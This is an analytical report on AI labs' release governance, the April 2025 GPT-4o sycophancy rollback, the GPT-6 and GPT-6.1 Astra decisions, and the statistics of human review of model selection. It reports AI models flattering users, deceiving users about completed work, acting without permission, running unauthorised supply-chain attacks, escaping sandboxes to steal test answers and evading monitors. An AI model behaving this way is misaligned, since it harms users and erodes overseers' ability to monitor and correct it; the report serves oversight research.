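The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. Leadership appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and can make decisions without the group. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The board's committee can review a release but doesn't have to approve each one, so a launch can go ahead before the committee has looked at it.

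OpenAI runs the capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. This may be a separate variant, so the reported scores may come from different weights than the ones users get. Such testing makes sense for estimating the worst case, but the scores are weak evidence of how the released model behaves. OpenAI also treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

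The automated tests mostly serve to rule out danger. If every score stays below its threshold, the group can conclude that the model is not at the High or Critical level and recommend no further action. If a score is above its threshold, the group weighs all the evidence before deciding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. The worst mistake would be for a test to miss a dangerous ability, because the inquiry could then end before any expert had tried the model. OpenAI guards against this with periodic deep dives that check whether the automated tests measure the right things.

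OpenAI automated these tests partly to keep up with its own releases. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new rules came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

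Many updates don't go through this process. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release externally, to systems that act on their own and are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to major changes in how people can use a model. OpenAI includes smaller updates only if their capability rises unexpectedly. A model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, so a team with 200 such variants could ship one without a new Capabilities Report. A company that updates often needs some exemption like this, because a full review of each checkpoint would be impractical at anything like Cursor's five-hour cycle. But fine-tuning can change how a model treats people without making it more capable.

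### Tests that block and tests that inform

OpenAI reviews ordinary ChatGPT updates through a separate process, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table shows how the company used each kind of evidence in spring 2025.

| Evidence | What it covered | Effect on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Informed the decision |
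| Spot checks by experienced staff | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | Invented facts and dishonest answers | Mostly tracked progress |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Informed the decision |

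For potentially frontier models, OpenAI added red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and tests for severe risks. It also checked answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. Even so, a model could pass the tests that can block a release and still give poor advice to people with no bad intentions.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, four parties can veto big advances in capability: the chief executive, the CSO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence, threat models and a review of past decisions. Because the reports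 follow the calendar, they describe the company's overall risk and don't replace a decision about each model.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's new policy depends on trust. It asks for a strong argument that the risks are acceptable, and Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so he calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. On that reading, a bad test result blocks a release only if someone with a veto finds it persuasive. The company can therefore respond to dangers that no test anticipated, but outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether a release broke the rules.

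When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company writes a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage that sets out this policy. The passage lists DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples, but the wording "such as" and "and/or" leaves open which of them must agree. The policy requires a response to an alert, but the quoted passage doesn't say that an alert automatically blocks release.

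All three companies therefore use thresholds to decide when senior people must get involved. OpenAI's rule is the closest to a gate because a model at the High level can't be deployed until its safeguards are judged sufficient, but people still make that judgment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, and its own staff had raised doubts about it.

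OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. For this update, the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

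Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose that signal costs a flattering answer 1 point, and three changes each give it back 0.4. Any one change leaves a penalty of 0.6 points, and any two leave a penalty of 0.2. All three turn the penalty into a bonus of 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery even though none of the changes did so separately. (These numbers are invented, and not every change need act through the reward.)

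OpenAI tested the changes together, which might have revealed the problem, but its offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those of behaviour. The small number of users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the pre-launch tests.

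OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the model, citing positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

### Why the metrics missed it

A model can answer mathematics and coding questions correctly and still praise a bad business plan. The offline evaluations missed this problem because they had no test for it.

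The A/B test's deeper fault was that it measured whether people liked the model's answers. People often like flattery, so flattery raised the score when it should have lowered it. The training reward used the same kind of feedback, so OpenAI was in effect checking the model with one of the signals used to train it.

Average ratings would have hidden some of the harm even if the people affected had complained. Suppose 60% of ratings for the old model are positive. The update raises this to 62% in 99% of conversations, but in the other 1% it encourages the user to do something dangerous, and all of those users give a thumbs-down. The overall figure still rises to 61.4%. In practice, some of those users would probably have given a thumbs-up, because people rate an answer before they see the results of following it.

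The testers had a better standard than popularity. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. But their evidence was vague. "Slightly off" doesn't identify a fault that anyone can measure or fix, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, blocking each one would have stopped many improvements. It would have been sensible to delay the launch long enough to find out what they were noticing, which takes far less confidence than rejecting the model.

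### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI watched early use and internal signals for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company could do this quickly because it still had a version it knew worked.

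OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block it.
- Block launches on the basis of approximate measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.
- Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
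- Add tests of sycophancy, and improve both the offline evaluations and the A/B tests.
- In some cases, let users who want to give feedback try a model before launch.
- Announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block a release because of impressions most directly addresses the decision to release this update, since impressions were the only evidence against it. The new tests will help catch sycophancy, but the next unwanted behaviour may again be one that nobody has written a test for.

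The *Preparedness Framework* would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update, even though OpenAI had published a new version of it nine days before the rollout began. Flattery is not one of the framework's three tracked capabilities, and the new version also moved persuasion out of the framework. In its account of the failure, OpenAI acknowledged that it had reviewed general behaviour less rigorously and less formally than tracked safety risks.

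### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

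For this level, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. That complies with the framework if the stricter requirements count as the standards it required. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was also looking to revise the framework.

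By 1 September OpenAI was planning a limited release of Astra. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model that the company intended to release after deciding that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI based its case for release on safeguards and a comparison with an earlier model. Its *Path to Astra* describes several layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusal training, classifiers that check activity, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that the company tested Astra against known ways around its refusals and ran new automated attacks. It also reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

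An outside test gave the opposite result. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain, for instance by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though the institute gave it fewer tests. Astra sometimes went ahead after being told that anything not on a list was out of bounds, and sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope before taking it.

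These results don't prove that OpenAI's were wrong. The institute tested without OpenAI's usual safeguards, on much narrower tasks than the alignment evaluations, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But both organisations were testing whether a model stays within its authorised limits, and they disagreed about which of two models was better. A rule forbidding any regression on this quality would have passed Astra on one set of tests and blocked it on the other.

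OpenAI released Astra with better alignment scores but also with a known drawback. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, which means that a monitor has more trouble spotting unsafe behaviour from the model's written reasoning and actions. A monitor is most useful when the alignment scores turn out to be wrong, so better scores can't simply make up for weaker monitorability.

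### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

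Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain told the newspaper the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. The benefit, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, was that the new version was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that persists at hard tasks may also fail to stop and ask. In a weighted average of scores, the gain in persistence could have outweighed the loss in honesty and restraint, but OpenAI's decision was closer to a no-regression gate.

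The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report mentioned two safety evaluations without naming them. So outsiders can't tell how far the scores fell, how much of the fall might have been noise, or where "the bar" was.

The decision suggests that OpenAI kept part of its 2025 promise, because honesty and respect for a user's instructions were reasons to stop a launch. But it was an easier case than GPT-4o, which had good test results and only people's impressions against it, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the tests. It is unknown whether OpenAI would now hold back a model that scored well if experienced testers felt uneasy about it.

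Holding this model back was also a smaller loss for the company than abandoning a whole generation would have been. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI rejected one candidate but kept its base model, from which it hoped to start new reinforcement learning runs. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards.

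David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his essay in *The Atlantic*, which argues that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's argument is about the company's culture and doesn't identify a particular launch that should have failed. It is still relevant to how much a signatory can rely on the reports, because he was the lead writer of the one on Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

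### Approval before internal use and training

A release decision comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while it is still internal. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, both involving versions the public could not access. In one, models being tested for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to get the answers to the test. In the other, a model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

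In August, OpenAI began to require evidence before some training could continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements had taken effect.

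On 28 September OpenAI proposed making such evidence a general requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* had already suggested applying the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

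A safety case has to state a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training", along with the evidence for it and the risks that remain. The person signing off a release can then challenge a particular step, whereas with a table of scores they have to work out for themselves why those scores make the release acceptable. A safety case can still be wrong, particularly if its writers failed to think of a danger. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

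The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the technical guidelines:

- Agents and people should both review the training data, and graders should penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.
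- Staff should attack the isolated environment with checkpoints from the training run itself, after a safety analysis, to find gaps before later checkpoints do.
- A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before a misaligned action causes harm.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, and they name who should approve a run. Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a requirement to record dissent by asking in advance how the run might go wrong. He would add the board and members of the technical staff so that the veto doesn't belong to one level of management. Having three approvers is a real change from the 2025 release procedure, in which the safety committee advises and one leader decides. The benefit would depend on whether each approver could stop a run alone.

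An incident just before the proposal shows why approval at the start of a run isn't enough. Under rules OpenAI had described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security. On 20 September, a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also built a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That shortens the delay in carrying out an order to stop, but most of the delay in September may have come before anyone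 gave the order.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The evidence differs between stages. During research, the company is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can reach many more systems, so its alignment and the controls built into those systems matter more. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's safety committee, but doesn't promise that the group will review every one.

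### Legal duties and outside assessors

The legal duties attach mainly to companies. Under OpenAI's plan for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees systemic risk, is responsible in the EU. For models covered by the rules, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. It counts a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than its own definition of severe harm. Outside experts "may" contribute to the assessment, so release under this framework does not require an independent auditor's approval. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September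 2026 calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but the Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement under which companies police themselves.

OpenAI presents its new outside assessors as part of how it is meeting that accord. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the work, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

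| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using sampled checkpoints and records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

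This is more access than a published safety report provides, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Apollo's six-person team will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. But these assessments address particular questions, and a release does not require approval from any of the four organisations.

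In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors fall well short of this because they are brief, limit whom the assessors can speak to, and don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made a similar criticism and said the arrangement would make it easy to hide problems. OpenAI says the terms balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence. Of the planned work, a follow-up by Transluce comes closest to addressing the release decision itself. It is intended for early 2027 and would include information on how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model.

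## Whether people can review selections among thousands of candidates

The people who approve a release couldn't review every candidate themselves. Reading 200 answers from each of 1,000 candidates, at two minutes an answer, would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people.

All that reading still wouldn't reliably identify the best candidate. With 200 answers per candidate, a 70% pass rate has a standard error of 3.2 points. If 1,000 candidates were all equally good, the highest human score would be about 10 points too high because of selection bias, which also affects automatic scores.

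### How much reading a decision takes

Comparing two good candidates takes more reading than most people expect. If people truly prefer one candidate by δ more than 50%, the number of comparisons needed to detect this is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. The table assumes four minutes per comparison, because the reviewer reads two answers.

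| True preference for the better candidate | Comparisons needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 13 |
| 55% | 784 | 52 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 327 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 1,307 |

Neighbouring checkpoints probably belong in the bottom half of this table, since even the best of Frick and colleagues' nine models was preferred to the worst only about 56% of the time.

Rare failures are also hard to find by reading. If a candidate fails on a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no failure in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. A reviewer who reads 300 answers and finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a product with a million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 bad conversations a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 answers without a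 failure, or 1,000 hours of reading at two minutes per answer.

### How far people agree with each other

These figures are calculated as if every human verdict were correct, but people often disagree about which answer is better. Touvron and colleagues had three annotators independently judge each comparison in their human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, using a 7-point scale. The annotators' agreement, measured with Gwet's AC2 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat model and ChatGPT, and highest when one was clearly better. People are therefore least consistent on the close comparisons that a final selection usually involves.

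The result can also depend on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

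These disagreements mostly cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha shows that this was partly luck. Changing the group of annotators typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, and one pair of models was only 0.8 points apart. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance that the ranking would change is 86%. That figure extrapolates from only six models, and the win rates of checkpoints from one run might shift together because the checkpoints write in a similar style. Even so, two checkpoints a point apart could easily change places if the developer hired different people.

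A few raters can't replace many, however much each one reads. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that earlier methods treated the labels on each item as independent, although one person usually labels many items, and recommends having more people rate each item. If raters differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 4 points, an average over five raters will be off by about 1.8 points, even if each reads thousands of answers. This error mostly cancels if the same five people rate both candidates, but they may not be available when the next candidate is ready. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to assess models on executive decisions, concludes that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study. A developer who wants to compare this month's checkpoint with last month's should therefore have people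 rate last month's again alongside the new one.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers who see a machine's recommendation before they decide may simply follow it. Psychologists call such undue deference automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. In a release review, a reviewer would make the first kind of error by approving a candidate because an evaluator wrongly rated it safe, and the second by overlooking a fault that no test covers.

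Some of the strongest evidence comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, which were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops are very large for experts doing familiar work, though they may overstate the harm compared with having no suggestion, since the correct suggestions may have helped.

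*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a task closer to checking a judge's verdicts. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some of them. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which figures counted.

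Deference doesn't fully explain the low scores on conceptual errors. On one table the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules. Participants got that table right only 21% of the time, though people who always deferred would have scored 100%. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of deference from the difficulty of the task. The low scores probably reflect both, and a release reviewer therefore needs enough expertise to judge the selection.

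The comparisons between participants are more informative. People who had expressed more negative views of AI in an earlier survey missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. When people had to type in the correct value to reject a suggestion, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That tradeoff may be fine for a table of emissions, but it is less attractive in a safety review, where missing a fault usually does more harm than a false alarm.

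*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three of the nine that also did so found much weaker effects. Many of the others paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. This suggests that experienced staff may be less prone to the bias when they review releases, although the radiologists also had relevant expertise. There is less evidence on errors of omission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, says that its design captures only errors of commission.

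### What people can review instead

People can examine the parts of a selection that affect many candidates or matter most to users, even though they can't read everything. The table gives one possible plan for 1,000 candidates, allowing two minutes for each answer and four for each comparison.

| What people review | Amount | Hours | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selection rule, before it runs | A few pages | A few | Whether it rewards the right things |
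| The winner against each discarded candidate | 999 comparisons | 67 | Whether the rule beats choosing at random |
| Answers on which evaluators disagree, plus some random ones | 400 answers | 13 | Where the evaluators go wrong |
| Three finalists against each other | 784 comparisons per pair | 157 | Whether people prefer one at least 55% of the time |
| New answers from the winner | 300 answers | 10 | Whether its failure rate is below about 1% |

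The whole plan takes about 250 hours, a little over a week for a team of five. That is practical for a major release but not for a new checkpoint every five hours, as at Cursor. A company on that schedule could still review the rule once a month and sample answers from the checkpoints it has already shipped.

Reviewing the rule is the best use of time because the rule affects every later decision. Some of its settings, such as whether to correct a judge's scores for length, depend on values that people have to supply. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this correction helped on a benchmark where people didn't share the judge's preference for longer answers. On Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, longer answers did rank higher, and the correction reduced the share of the true top two that the method found from 58% to 52%. GPT-4 produced Nectar's rankings,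 though, and may have favored length too. The developer has to decide whether users would value the extra length.

People can also try the rule on old candidates whose quality is known from use. If the rule would have chosen a model that the company later withdrew, it needs another test or a different threshold.

The 999 comparisons with discarded candidates measure how often people prefer the winner, to within about 3 percentage points. If they prefer it only 50% of the time, the selection has achieved little, however high the winner's scores. The comparisons don't reveal whether the software discarded an exceptional candidate. To look for one, the team could test 60 discarded candidates chosen at random. If 5% of the discards were much better than the winner, the sample would include at least one of them 95% of the time. But detecting a 60% preference takes about 200 comparisons per candidate,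 or 800 hours for all 60.

People can find mistakes with little effort by reading the cases where evaluators disagree, because at least one evaluator must be wrong. But if they read only those cases, they will miss the mistakes that evaluators share. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled 90 items by how far published abstracts had answered a scientific question. Their agreement was only 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas pairs of models scored between 0.20 and 0.71. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with a person, so agreement between models was weak evidence that they were right.

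The plan includes random answers to catch mistakes that both judges make. Suppose two judges disagree on 300 of 2,000 answers and share a mistake on 5% of the other 1,700. Reading all 300 disagreements would find none of those 85 shared mistakes, while reading 100 random answers from the 1,700 would find about five.

### Correcting many automatic scores with a few human ones

People can also label a random sample of answers and use it to correct the judge's score on the full set:

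corrected score = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 74% of a candidate's 2,000 answers. People label 200 of them at random and find that the judge wrongly passed 18 and wrongly failed 6. The average difference between the human labels and the judge's is (6 − 18) / 200, or −6 points, so the corrected score is 68%. The team doesn't need to know why the judge passed too many answers, since a random sample reflects all its errors in the right proportions.

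The combined estimate is also more precise than one based only on the 200 human labels. Its standard error is about 2.5 points instead of 3.3, which would otherwise take about 340 labels. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ is a refinement of it. As with the correction for sensitivity and specificity, each candidate needs its own labelled sample.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many labels this can save. Suppose a team wants the precision of n* human ratings and has N judge ratings. If R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain, solving Kim's equation for the number of human ratings gives

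n = N × (1 − R²) / (N / n* − R²)

With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, the team needs only 65 human ratings. More judge ratings would barely reduce that number, because n cannot fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

Judges are often much worse at predicting human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's preferences matched people's 68% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.18. That correlation gives an R² of 0.03, which, by the formula, lowers the number of human ratings needed from 200 to 194.

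The savings are also limited when the candidate may be as good as its judge, which is common at the frontier. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, and they found even smaller savings in practice. Kim's example saves two thirds, so it needs a judge that is better at the task than the candidate.

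Using ten times as many labels for checking predictably cuts the margin of error by about two thirds, whereas under the MIT bound, ten times as many training comparisons may increase the best possible gain by only about a fifth.

### Choosing which answers people label

Several papers from 2026 try to get more from each label by choosing carefully which answers people label. One way is to have people label more of the kinds of answers that the judge scores unreliably. Kim gives an example with 500 answers of each of two kinds, where the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in human ratings for one kind and 30% for the other. Under the most efficient plan, people label 33 answers of the first kind and 61 of the second. The advantage over labelling both kinds at the same rate is modest. It reaches 12.9% when the judge is very good on one kind and very poor on the other (R² of 0.8 and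 0.1), but is barely over 2% when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that a simple method is hard to improve on. The method sorts all the answers into ten groups by judge score, has people label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human verdicts with each group weighted by its size. The sample therefore has about the same mix of high-scoring and low-scoring answers as the full set. On three datasets of human preferences, sampling without these groups gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% larger. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5%.

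The researchers also tried giving more labels to groups where the judge's confidence seemed lower. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated a system's highest-scoring answers as almost certain to have good supporting evidence, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people found that 23% of those answers lacked support. Using a judge's confidence to decide which answers people should check is risky, because its confidence may be high on its most serious mistakes.

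Better estimates also didn't always lead to a better choice between systems. The confidence-based method estimated quality more accurately than the simple method for 13 of the 19 systems. But with 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the simple method. Choosing a winner depends on errors in the differences between systems, so a large error for one strong system can matter more than small improvements for several weak ones. With 350 labels per system, both methods were wrong less than 1% of the time. That would require 350,000 labels for 1,000 candidates, but 1,050 for three finalists.

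*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how well a judge agrees with people overall. The method draws 20 random sets of answers and measures how closely the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label the set whose level of agreement is closest to that for all the answers. Compared with labelling one random set, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels.

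Unlike random sampling, though, it can give a biased estimate, because it relies on the assumption that a set typical of how models agree with each other is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. That assumption is reasonable for routine monitoring, but a random sample is safer for an audit meant to catch mistakes that models share.

### Is approving the winner a review?

A critic could say that none of this amounts to reviewing the selection. The people who approve a release see only finalists chosen by software, usually through summaries of scores from the same evaluators. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's outputs as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, so the summary may not even include an estimate of how wrong the judge could be. Even a detailed summary may lack independent evidence.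 The review packet in Meta's autoresearch loop included full records, but one model had written the tasks, attempted them and graded the results. Reviewers also can't tell whether a better candidate was discarded, since nobody has read the discarded ones. If they reject the winner, they may just get the runner-up from the same ranking.

The reply is that people in other fields control quality without looking at most of what they approve. Factories use acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch under a rule fixed in advance. A typical plan might test 80 items and accept the batch if no more than two are defective. A batch with 1% defective items passes about 95% of the time, and one with 8% defective passes about 4% of the time. Testing 80 items may be enough for a batch of 10,000 because the sample is random, the standard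 is clear, and the factory can't ship a rejected batch.

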